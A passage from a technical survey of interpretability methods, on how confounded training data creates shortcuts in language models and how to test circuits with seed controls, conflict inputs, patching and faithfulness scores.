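Training also depends on a *random seed*, which determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds, even when only the initial weights differed. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share nearly all their initial weights, so they should vary less. But in the contests between pairs of features on Qwen3-1.7B, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

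With $n$ pairs, let $c_i$ be the name's influence on the confounded model with seed $i$, and $b_i$ its influence on the balanced model. The estimated effect of the confound and its standard error are

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - b_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This error reflects variation between training runs. An interval calculated over test questions reflects only the choice of questions, and with a single run it can look far too precise.

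In *Deneb-Vritra*, the model followed an option's name on 52.7% of conflict inputs before fine-tuning and 58.8% after. The 95% interval for the increase, calculated over questions, is 2.4 to 9.8 points. But three more runs of the same recipe gave 54.6%, 47.8% and 55.8%. The average of the four runs is only 1.6 points above the original model, and one run is below it. The evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the shortcut is therefore weak.

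Comparing the models' internals needs its own baseline, a pair of models trained on the same data with different seeds. If those two models already differ in which attention heads matter, a similar difference between the confounded and balanced models is only weak evidence of the confound's effect.

### Names against descriptions

The model in *Deneb-Vritra* is Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses among options without generating text. It reads a text, a question and all the options in one pass. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description of what belongs under it. The description is therefore the core feature, and the name is the confound.

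The researchers built conflict inputs from 951 questions by moving every name onto the next option's description. A complaint about an invoice still belongs under the option that describes payment problems, but the name "billing" is now on a different option. They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples with the original names, then repeated the fine-tuning with renamed copies of some examples added. In the main version, the copies used either neutral names (letters, numbers or random strings) or names moved onto other descriptions. Two further versions used only neutral names or only moved names.

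| Training | Follows the name | Follows the description | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 52.7% | 29.8% | 69.9% |
| Original names | 58.8% | 33.1% | 86.4% |
| With neutral-name copies | 51.6% | 41.0% | 85.7% |
| With all four kinds of copy | 10.9% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| With moved-name copies | 6.8% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

The drop from 58.8% to 10.9% is much too large to be explained by the random seed. Four runs of the plain recipe ranged from 47.8% to 58.8%, and three runs of the name-randomised recipe ranged from 7.5% to 10.9%. Ordinary accuracy barely differs between the two recipes, so a standard test would not have detected the change.

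Neutral names fail for the same reason as deleting the actor's name from every review: trusting the name never causes an error.

Name randomisation also worked on rearrangements that the training hadn't included. The name-randomised model followed the name on only 2.6% of questions when the names were shuffled in ways that weren't simple shifts. The model generalised less well to new sets of options. In a second pair of models, trained without two of the four option sets, the name-randomised model followed the name on 9.2% of questions from familiar sets and 27.3% of those from new ones. The plain model did so on 53.7% and 68.2%, respectively.

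The two models aren't perfectly matched, because the name-randomised one trained on 3,579 examples, 27% more than the plain one, over the same number of passes. The extra examples probably don't explain the result, since adding neutral-name copies didn't remove the shortcut. More importantly, the name-randomised data are still far from balanced. The 761 added copies are of four kinds, and only one kind has moved names, so there are about 190 conflict examples if the researchers used the four kinds equally often. The name therefore still indicates the right option in more than 90% of the examples with meaningful names. These few exceptions changed the model's behaviour strikingly, but names remained useful for predicting the right option during training.

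### A shortcut that is still there

To see what had changed inside, the researchers used attention knockout. Laya has a marker token in front of each option and reads that option's score from the marker, so information about a name or description has to reach the marker to count. They blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name, or to its description, in layers 14 to 17 of 28. On a sample of 320 conflict inputs, the models followed the name at these rates:

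| Blocked attention | Plain fine-tune | Name-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| To the name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| To the description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% | 55.9% |
| To the description, all layers | 88.1% | 68.8% |

In the plain model, these four layers carry most of the name's influence. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in any four-layer window had little effect.

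Blocking the description in the name-randomised model raises use of the shortcut from 11.2% to 55.9%. The path from the name to the marker must therefore still work, but the description overrides it on ordinary conflict inputs. The second pair of models gave nearly the same result, with a rise from 15.9% to 58.1%.

A simpler test, with no conflict between names and descriptions, supports this. When every description was deleted, the name-randomised model still chose the right option 83.0% of the time, almost as often as the plain model. Also blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced its accuracy to 24.8%. Both models use names, in much the same layers.

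It is less clear whether the name's own influence stayed the same. Suppose the name adds 5 to an option's score and the description adds 3, so the model follows the name when they conflict. Training could raise the description's contribution to 9, or lower the name's to 2 and raise the description's to 4. Either way, the model would follow the description, and it would return to the name if the description were missing. With descriptions blocked in all layers, the name-randomised model followed the name less often than the plain model (68.8% against 88.1%). This suggests that the name's influence also shrank, although some information from the descriptions may have reached the markers by another route.

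A linear probe could identify an option's name from its marker as early as the first layer in both models, and its accuracy never differed between them by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Why a correlation of 0.04 doesn't prove a new circuit

One ablation result seems to point the other way. The researchers ablated each of Laya's 448 attention heads in turn and measured how much this reduced the name's lead over the description on conflict inputs. The rank correlation of these head effects was 0.65 between the two plain fine-tunes, which had trained on different sets of options, but only 0.04 between the plain and name-randomised versions. An analyst could take this to mean that name randomisation had created a new circuit.

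That doesn't follow, partly because the name has so little effect in the name-randomised model. When effects are small, noise determines much of their order. A standard formula from statistics gives the approximate result:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of each one's variation that isn't noise. With made-up reliabilities of 0.6 in the plain model and 0.05 in the name-randomised one, the correlation would be only 0.17 even if both models had identical name-reading heads. The researchers also warn that the small name effect lowers the correlation by construction.

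A second problem is that heads that carry descriptions also affect the measure, because it is the score of the option with the right name minus the score of the option with the right description. These heads are likely to dominate the list for a model that mostly follows descriptions, so the two lists could differ completely even if both models read names with the same heads. Repeating the ablations with the descriptions blocked in both models would be a fairer comparison.

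The study has broader limits. A language model wrote all the texts, the inputs averaged only 101 tokens, and all five models studied internally share one architecture. Of the 12 predictions the researchers wrote down and could later score, 9 failed. They had expected the model to read names with a few heads in the first third of the network, but the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. The failed predictions don't invalidate the measurements, but they show that the researchers couldn't anticipate how this model works, so their explanations need testing on other models.

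### Where the difference between the models lies

Because the models in a pair share an architecture, an analyst can copy parts from one to the other. The researchers copied layers from the name-randomised model into the plain one and tested the result on two option sets that they hadn't used to choose components. The plain model followed the name on 75.0% of these conflict inputs. Copying layers 0 to 13 reduced this to 35.0%, copying layers 14 to 27 to 35.6%, and copying everything to 14.4%. Each half alone provided about two thirds of the full improvement, so the shares total well over 100%. In the second pair, the halves provided 21% and 45%.

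Both results suggest that the repair involves layers outside 14 to 17, where the markers read the names. For instance, the early layers may give later layers clearer representations of the descriptions. However, copying layers between models is a rough test because it combines layers that were not trained together.

Tsoy and Konstantinov avoided this problem by letting the parts adapt to each other during training. Consider a network split into an early and a late part. Let $E_{CS}$ be its error rate on clean test images when the early part learned from clean data and the late part from skewed data, with the other combinations written in the same way. The damage done by the skewed data is then

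$$E_{SS} - E_{CC} = (E_{SS} - E_{CS}) + (E_{CS} - E_{CC}).$$

The first bracket measures how much the early part's skewed training increases the late part's use of the shortcut. The second measures how much the late part fails to use core features that the early part still provides. The difference $E_{SC} - E_{CC}$ measures how much information about the core features the early part has lost, because retraining the late part on clean data can't recover it.

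They split four kinds of image network into six blocks each and trained them on three datasets. No single block accounted for all of the damage. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the surface feature, and later layers mostly by losing core features. The blocks' contributions usually didn't add up to 100%, much as with the copied halves of Laya. The pattern also varied with the dataset and the architecture, so the same layers may not be responsible in language models. The results are still a reason to look for a confound's effects beyond the layers that detect it.

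### Replaced, suppressed or reweighted

Balancing can change a shortcut's mechanism in several ways. The two-weight classifier of names and opinions makes the differences clear if it gains a gate $g$ on the name:

$$z = w_c x_c + g\, w_s x_s.$$

| Outcome | Change | If the analyst blocks the opinion | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | $w_s$ falls to about zero | Model guesses | Shortcut stays away |
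| Suppressed | $g$ closes in familiar conditions | Model mostly guesses while $g$ is closed | Shortcut returns where $g$ opens |
| Reweighted | $w_c$ grows relative to $w_s$ | Model follows the name | Shortcut returns where opinions are unclear |

All three models could give identical answers on the conflict inputs used for testing, even though only the first has lost the shortcut. The option-name model fits reweighting best, so it will probably fall back on option names when descriptions are vague.

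An earlier matched comparison found that a model fine-tuned on balanced data still encoded the information behind a shortcut. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using ten seeds for each version of the data. Among other things, they measured the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognised women than men in it. Subsampling the data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but probes could still extract gender from the model about as easily as before. When the researchers retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

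In this case balancing had mainly changed how the last layer used the representations, although another measure of bias stayed low after retraining. The result was different when the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped made gender harder to extract from the representations, and much of the reduction in bias survived retraining.

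Fine-tuning can suppress an ability through very few neurons. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* describes fine-tuning that exploits a spurious correlation by adding a "wrapper", a small local change on top of a pretrained ability. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the pretraining task and reduced it on the new one. In this case the wrapper implemented the shortcut and the older ability survived fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on balanced data could hide an older shortcut in the same way.

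The order of training matters too. A balanced model in a matched pair starts from the base model, whereas an analyst who repairs a faulty model starts from one that already has the shortcut. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that fine-tuning image models on clean data could be insufficient to remove their reliance on a surface feature. It also offers a way to compare two models without choosing components. The analyst moves along the straight line between their weights,

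$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{shortcut}} + t\,\theta_{\text{clean}},$$

and measures the loss at each point. Between a model that relied on the feature and one that ignored it, the loss generally rose along the way. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start out close together, so the absence of such a rise would be weaker evidence that they work alike.

### When imbalanced data gave better results

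The clearest signs of replacement come from small transformers trained from scratch, where balanced data often did worse. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained models to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to the largest number alone. They varied the share $r$ of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer and ran 30 seeds per setting. They counted a run as successful if the model ever classified all 2,048 conflict inputs correctly.

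| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang attribute the result in the second row to *shortcut saturation*. At $r = 0.9$, the model soon gets the majority examples right with high confidence, so they stop changing its weights. The exceptions still produce large errors, and these move the model towards the true rule. A one-layer model apparently lacks the capacity to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut.

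The internal measurements are consistent with replacement of the shortcut circuit. In the larger model at $r = 0.9$, attention at first ranked the numbers almost perfectly by size, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation later fell to 0.68. Successful runs ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in unsuccessful ones. At $r = 0.5$, no strong shortcut circuit formed that could be replaced.

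Chou and Hoang acknowledge that this analysis is correlational. One of its main measurements also has a simpler explanation. At the end of training at $r = 0.9$, the exceptions' average gradient was about 17 times as large as the majority's in the two-layer model and about 9 times as large in the one-layer model. But whenever training stops changing the weights, the two groups' contributions to the gradient must cancel, so $0.9\,g_{\text{majority}} + 0.1\,g_{\text{exceptions}} = 0$, which already requires a ratio of 9. The one-layer models had this imbalance and kept using the shortcut, so large gradients from the exceptions aren't enough to remove it.

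The task itself may explain much of the benefit. With balanced data, a model that knows whether four of the five numbers are odd or even can still only guess whether the sum of all five is odd or even, so training doesn't reward a partial solution. A useful shortcut gives training a starting point. Vompa and Tammet suggested a similar explanation when their small transformer stopped learning after they removed the shortcuts. Film reviews are different because a model that recognises only some expressions of opinion already does better than chance.

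The results also varied between tasks. With numbers from 0 to 10, the larger model succeeded in every run, even on balanced data. In one version with three possible answers, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model. Under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached perfect accuracy at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of them later lost it. These results don't justify leaving a known confound in a fine-tuning dataset, but they do mean an analyst has to check whether the balanced model learned the task at all.

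Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, varied the balance between two tasks instead of between a confound and a label. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with worked examples in the prompt showing which. The balanced curriculum kept the tasks equally common throughout training, while the imbalanced one moved gradually from a 90:10 mixture to 50:50. All 100 imbalanced runs learned to handle new strings, compared with 22 of 100 balanced runs.

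The curricula also produced different circuits. When the researchers ablated second-layer attention in the models that had succeeded, accuracy in balanced models fell to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In imbalanced models, accuracy fell to 2% on the first symbol but stayed at 99% on the last, a task for which these models mostly used the second layer's MLP block. Patching confirmed that balanced models used one shared route for both tasks, while imbalanced models used partly separate routes.

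Separate routes made later fine-tuning more precise. When the researchers trained the models to refuse one of the two tasks, balanced models also began refusing the other, much more than imbalanced models did. Refusal used the components that had already mattered for the tasks. A shortcut with its own route might likewise be easier to remove, but the experiment didn't test this. The curricula differ in overall proportions as well as order. A mixture that moves steadily from 90:10 to 50:50 contains 70% of one task over the whole of training, which could explain part of the effect.

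### Comparisons in generative language models

Few studies of generative language models have compared circuits before and after a shortcut is removed. The closest study is about *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four versions of it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then examined the small group of attention heads they had earlier found to carry hints to the answer.

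All four methods made the models follow the trained kind of hint less often. Resetting the known heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%, so the old circuit was still in use. For the two methods that train a model's internal activations or attention patterns to match those without the hint, the repair was mainly in earlier layers. Copying either of two blocks of attention weights from layers before the circuit into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers.

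The remaining errors, though, are only the cases in which training failed, so they can't show what happens to the circuit when the repair succeeds. Most also involved kinds of hint that the training hadn't covered. The evidence on successful repairs is only correlational. In Gemma, with the same two methods, attention to the hint from the heads that read it was about a fifth lower on corrected questions and almost unchanged on the others.

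The behaviour fits suppression better than replacement, because those two methods removed less than a tenth of hint-following in either model when the hint came at the end of the prompt. In training, the hint had always come before the question. The models also did not learn to judge hints, since correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is understandable because a model can satisfy all of these training objectives by ignoring all hints.

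The study also shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a matched control. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to prompts without hints reduced its following of the trained hint by two thirds as much as the corresponding consistency method did, although the same control made hint-following worse in Llama. After a later 125 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, hint-following rose in both the repaired Gemma and the original model. When the researchers subtracted the original model's rise, they found no clear loss of the repair.

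Further training can also strengthen an existing circuit. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The influence of hints grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models they measured how much of this change came from attention. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and calculated

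$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{own}}},$$

where $s$ is the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the answer it names. A value of 1 would mean that the swap had moved the model all the way to the other version's level. For hints that suggested an answer, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever version received the swap.

The first controls were less clear. In one model, random sets of layers moved just as much of the difference when they happened to include the layer with the main head that passes on the hint. A second round excluded that layer, and no random set moved more than 0.3. The result is good evidence of reweighting within existing mechanisms, but the two versions differ by a whole stage of training rather than by one confound.

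Other studies use part of this design. Singh fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on data with different amounts of the same shortcut, but examined the models mainly with probes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of a method that averages predictions over edited inputs with that of models fine-tuned on shortcut-balanced data.

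The actor-name experiment would suit the full comparison. An analyst could fine-tune several GPT-2 models on the reviews with the planted names, and several more on the same reviews with those names split equally between positive and negative labels. Patching the path from the name to the late attention heads in both groups would show whether balancing had removed the association or only reduced its effect on the answer.

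## Choosing the inputs on which a circuit is found and tested

The inputs an analyst chooses for patching any of these models can determine which component appears to do the task. For example, in a film-review model with only two attention heads, head A reads the actor's name and adds 4 to the logit difference for a popular actor or subtracts 4 for an unpopular one. Head B reads the reviewer's opinion and adds 1 for praise or subtracts 1 for criticism. The model answers "positive" when the total is above zero, so the actor's name always determines its answer.

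Suppose the analyst starts with a favourable review of the popular actor's film, where the total is 5, and tries three counterfactuals:

| What changes | Logit difference | Change from head A | Change from head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and opinion | 5 to −5 | −8 (80%) | −2 (20%) |
| Opinion only | 5 to 3 | 0 | −2 (100%) |
| Name only | 5 to −3 | −8 (100%) | 0 |

When the name and opinion change together, A looks like the head that does the task, and patching A alone reverses the answer while patching B alone does not. When only the opinion changes, B explains the whole effect and A seems irrelevant. An analyst who used only pairs of the second kind would correctly identify B as a sentiment head but could miss that B never determines the answer.

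Comparing positive with negative reviews from a confounded file, instead of using matched pairs, gives nearly the same result as changing both properties at once. If the name agrees with the label 95% of the time, the average difference between positive and negative reviews is 7.2 for A and 2 for B, so A's share of the effect is 78%.

### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

Let $s$ be +1 for the popular actor and −1 for the unpopular one, and let $c$ be +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. Suppose a head's output is $o = as + bc$. If both properties change from −1 to +1, the output changes by $2(a+b)$. A change of 8 is consistent with a head that responds only to the name ($a=4$, $b=0$), only to the opinion ($a=0$, $b=4$) or equally to both ($a=b=2$). More pairs of this kind would still determine only $a+b$. The two effects can be measured separately with pairs that change only the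 name, which give $2a$, and pairs that change only the opinion, which give $2b$.

A head may also respond to the name more strongly in some reviews than in others:

$$o = as + bc + d\,sc.$$

Changing both properties leaves $sc$ the same, so such pairs can't be used to measure $d$. Changing only the name shifts the output by $2(a+d)$ in favourable reviews and $2(a-d)$ in hostile ones. With $a=3$ and $d=1$, these shifts are 8 and 4, so an analyst who used only favourable reviews would measure an effect twice as large as the one in hostile reviews.

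The analyst should therefore vary each property while holding the other fixed, at both of the other's values. Half of the resulting inputs are conflict inputs, because changing either the name or the opinion in a review where they agree makes them disagree. The actor-name study of GPT-2 followed this rule only in part. Its counterfactual pairs changed only the name, and the researchers traced the circuit on positive reviews alone, though they then tested it on negative ones too.

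### Building pairs that differ in one property

The rule is harder to follow with real text. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the components that lead a model to predict a person or a thing as the next word. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They couldn't use an existing set of sentence pairs because the sentences in each pair differed only in the final noun, which is the word the model has to predict. The text before that noun was identical, so there was nothing to patch.

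They built new pairs by changing the verb. Each verb has other associations, so they used many verbs and compared the model's average scores for more than 400 nouns of each type. With a single target noun, a prompt about a ship might have favoured "captain" for reasons unrelated to whether a person was expected.

Patching requires the two texts in a pair to line up token by token. Of 16,305 pairs that passed a plausibility check, 9,532 had a noun and a verb that were each a single token in every model's vocabulary. Keeping only these pairs probably favours common words, which are more likely to be single tokens, so the results may not extend to rare ones.

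Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised. To control for these differences in their study of word frequency, Makou and colleagues used only lower-case words and matched word lengths across the frequency bands. This left 703 words in each band except the rarest, which had only 97 usable words, so they left it out of the main comparison.

Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, after which the model should repeat the target. The counterfactual version replaced the repeated words with random ones from the same frequency band, which removed the repetition without changing how common the words were.

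### When conflict inputs cancel out

Well-designed inputs can still give a wrong answer if the analyst averages over them carelessly. Suppose half of the reviews used to test the two-head model are conflict inputs, and the analyst measures the margin in favour of the correct label. The full model's margin is 5 when name and opinion agree and −3 when they conflict, so its average is 1. Head B alone has a margin of 1 everywhere, and head A alone has margins of 4 and −4. Ablating a head replaces its output with its average, which is zero for both. The faithfulness scores are then:

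| Circuit | Agreeing reviews | Conflict inputs | Computed from the overall averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A alone | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Head B alone | 0.2 | −0.33 | 1 |

The overall score implies that B is a perfect circuit and A contributes nothing, yet the model follows A on every review. Scoring the two groups separately avoids this problem, as does measuring the margin in favour of the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. The second method gives A an overall score of 1 and B a score of 0.

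Analysts often keep only inputs that the model gets right. Punzo and colleagues did so because they wanted to explain successful behaviour, and this left 45% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model. The same filter removes every conflict input for the two-head model. A pair that changes only the opinion always fails, because the model gives the same answer to both reviews and so one answer must be wrong. A pair passes only if the name changes along with the opinion, so the filter restores the confound that the analyst had removed.

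A property that never varies can also go unnoticed. If every test review mentions the popular actor, A always outputs 4, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing, and B again looks like a complete circuit. Rare properties are almost as easy to miss. If the name appeared in 0.3% of the reviews, as in the main GPT-2 experiment, and A output 4 on those and zero on the rest, its average contribution would be about 0.012, compared with 1 for B.

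### Different circuits for one computation

Even with well-matched inputs, a search can return different circuits for texts that the model treats alike. Makou and colleagues found this with common and rare words in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The training text of these models is public, so researchers can count how often each word occurs in it. The search method, ACDC, removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the model's output barely changes. If two connections have the same effect, ACDC may therefore keep either one.

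The simplest check is to repeat the search on new examples of the same kind. The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest Pythia model, overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. An analyst with only one circuit per band would have seen the low overlap between bands and could have taken it for evidence of specialised mechanisms.

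In a more direct test, the researchers took the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits, added them to the core shared by all conditions, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the connections' own band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. The small advantage on the connections' own band was statistically significant when the researchers replaced the ablated signals with activations from altered prompts, but not when they used averages, and it almost disappeared when they used zeros.

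They also moved the model's internal state at the last position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the moved state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

One result did look like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which contained more connections. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

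A circuit's accuracy also depends on whether researchers test it at the edge level or the source level. An *edge-level* test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A *source-level* test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If a film-review circuit contains a connection from an early MLP block to head A, the source-level test also keeps that block's connections to all the other heads. For the core shared by all conditions, accuracy was 0.22 higher at the source level than at the edge level in the smallest Pythia model, and 0.85 higher in the largest, where it rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97. A high source-level score may therefore provide little evidence about the connections in the published circuit.

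### One circuit for two mechanisms

Circuit searches can also make the reverse error of returning a single circuit for inputs that the model processes in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced this error by mixing two tasks in one dataset. They used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one by one. EAP-IG averages these estimates over all examples and keeps the highest-ranked connections, so the resulting circuit doesn't show whether different examples relied on different connections.

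One of the tasks was simple addition. The other was *entity binding*, in which a model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had these faithfulness scores:

| Inputs used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

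The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task's inputs, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two does well on both. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the faithfulness score. A circuit found on a mixture of film reviews could likewise combine a rule based on the actor's name, for reviews that mention the actor, with a rule based on the reviewer's opinion for the rest.

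Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, in three models. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the sampling noise in the test sets. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

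In the worst example they highlight, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The circuits they compared were the same size, each with 5% of the model's connections, so Makou and colleagues' explanation for one-way transfer doesn't apply here.

The overall count depends heavily on one task, since entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs and 70 of the 86 one-way results. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or two distinct mechanisms may share some parts. The seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model handles variants of the same task differently. Median structural overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54), so it would have been a poor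 substitute for these tests.

Their remedy is to group the examples before searching for circuits. For each example, they record which connections seem to matter, then cluster the examples by these patterns and find a separate circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, this produced seven clusters, none of which contained examples from both tasks. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so weakly. Random groups showed such a separation in two of the seven pairs.

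For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within single tasks, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which an analyst looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know. Clustering is more useful for suggesting confounds. If most reviews in one cluster mention the same actor, the analyst can build pairs that change only that name.

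### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

These comparisons assume that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better account of the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption without relying on a search method. They took published circuits, swapped some of their parts for others, and compared the resulting circuits at equal size. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They judged a circuit better if it was more likely to give the full model's answer, right or wrong, on unseen prompts. For one task they used accuracy instead.

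With the signals outside the circuit replaced by activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four language-model tasks. The average loss from relying on the score was small, at 1 to 4 percentage points. Replacing the signals with zeros caused far more serious errors. On a task of completing a range of years with a later year, the score then ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 26 points. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the error rate was 13.2% to 24.4% even with activations from other prompts.

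Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to *context distortion*. The circuit's components still compute, but they receive altered inputs from the rest of the model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to handle those altered inputs. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the error had persisted, the preference changed to the better circuit in 96. Because they selected these cases, the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

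The standard for judging which circuit is better also replaces signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the high error rates for zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation. But errors also occurred when the score and the standard used the same kind.

Choosing the inputs includes choosing the prompts that supply the replacement signals. In a test of the film-review circuit, these prompts should contain neutral names, or they may bring the popular actor's influence back into the run. It also helps to repeat the test with a different type of ablation and to check the circuit's actual answers on conflict inputs.

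### What a head appears to do

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the interpretation of a neuron in BERT can change with the dataset. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes later examples of this problem. Makelov and colleagues reported in 2023 that patching part of an activation can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In 2024, Friedman and colleagues found that simplified descriptions of a model can match it on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data.

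Alam's study of supposed bias heads shows how hard it can be to identify a head's role. The prompts that separated response length from the fairness label served the same purpose as conflict inputs. The head score correlated with length at −0.76 across all the prompts together, but at −0.68, +0.22, −0.28 and −0.03 within the four individual prompts. If the head measured length, the correlation would not vary so much between prompts.

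The label still coincided with the mention of a group's name, so the analyst had only the sum of two effects in the formula for a head's output. Alam suggests scoring the probabilities of fixed answers instead of free responses, or keeping the prompt the same for both labels.

Ablation didn't support the bias interpretation either. In every usable test, removing the selected heads slightly increased the number of unfair answers. To check that the method could detect an effect, Alam also removed the heads that scored high only on fair responses. Across the two models, 21 answers then changed from declining to picking a group, and none changed the other way. But another way of computing the scores selected different "bias" heads in Qwen, and removing those had the same effect as removing the "fair" ones. Alam suspects the scores reflect refusal more than bias.

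Two details of this audit apply to ablation studies generally. Removing different random sets of heads from the same layers of Qwen gave rates of unfair answers from 64% to 100%, so a comparison with one random set would have meant little. In Llama, one ablation appeared to reduce unfairness by almost 13 points, but it had made 31% of the responses impossible to classify rather than making the answers fairer.

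Researchers often support a claim about a head's role by showing that removing the head harms a behaviour, that a probe can read relevant information from it, and that restoring its activation undoes the harm. For stronger evidence, Quirke adds a fourth test, which moves the head's activation into a different prompt to see whether the supposed computation transfers too.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to add or subtract clock times. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on this task and by at most 0.486 on any other. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control that moved activations between prompts with the same operation, the increase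 was 1.338, so the activation evidently carried general information about its source prompt. Without the control, the first increase could have been mistaken for evidence that the activation carried a specific instruction to add.

None of the attention heads that Quirke put through the full test clearly transferred a computation. But the test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failed transfer is weak evidence that a head has no such role. To check the method, Quirke trained three small models and looked for a state that could override the requested operation, but found such a state in only one of them.

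To apply the transfer test to a suspected name head, the analyst should take the activation from a conflict input, because a source review in which name and opinion agree can't show which of the two the head reads. In the two-head model, the source could be a hostile review of the popular actor's film, and the recipient a favourable review of the unpopular actor's film. Moving A's activation from the source to the recipient changes the recipient's total from −3 to 5. If A read the opinion instead, the move would push the answer towards "negative".

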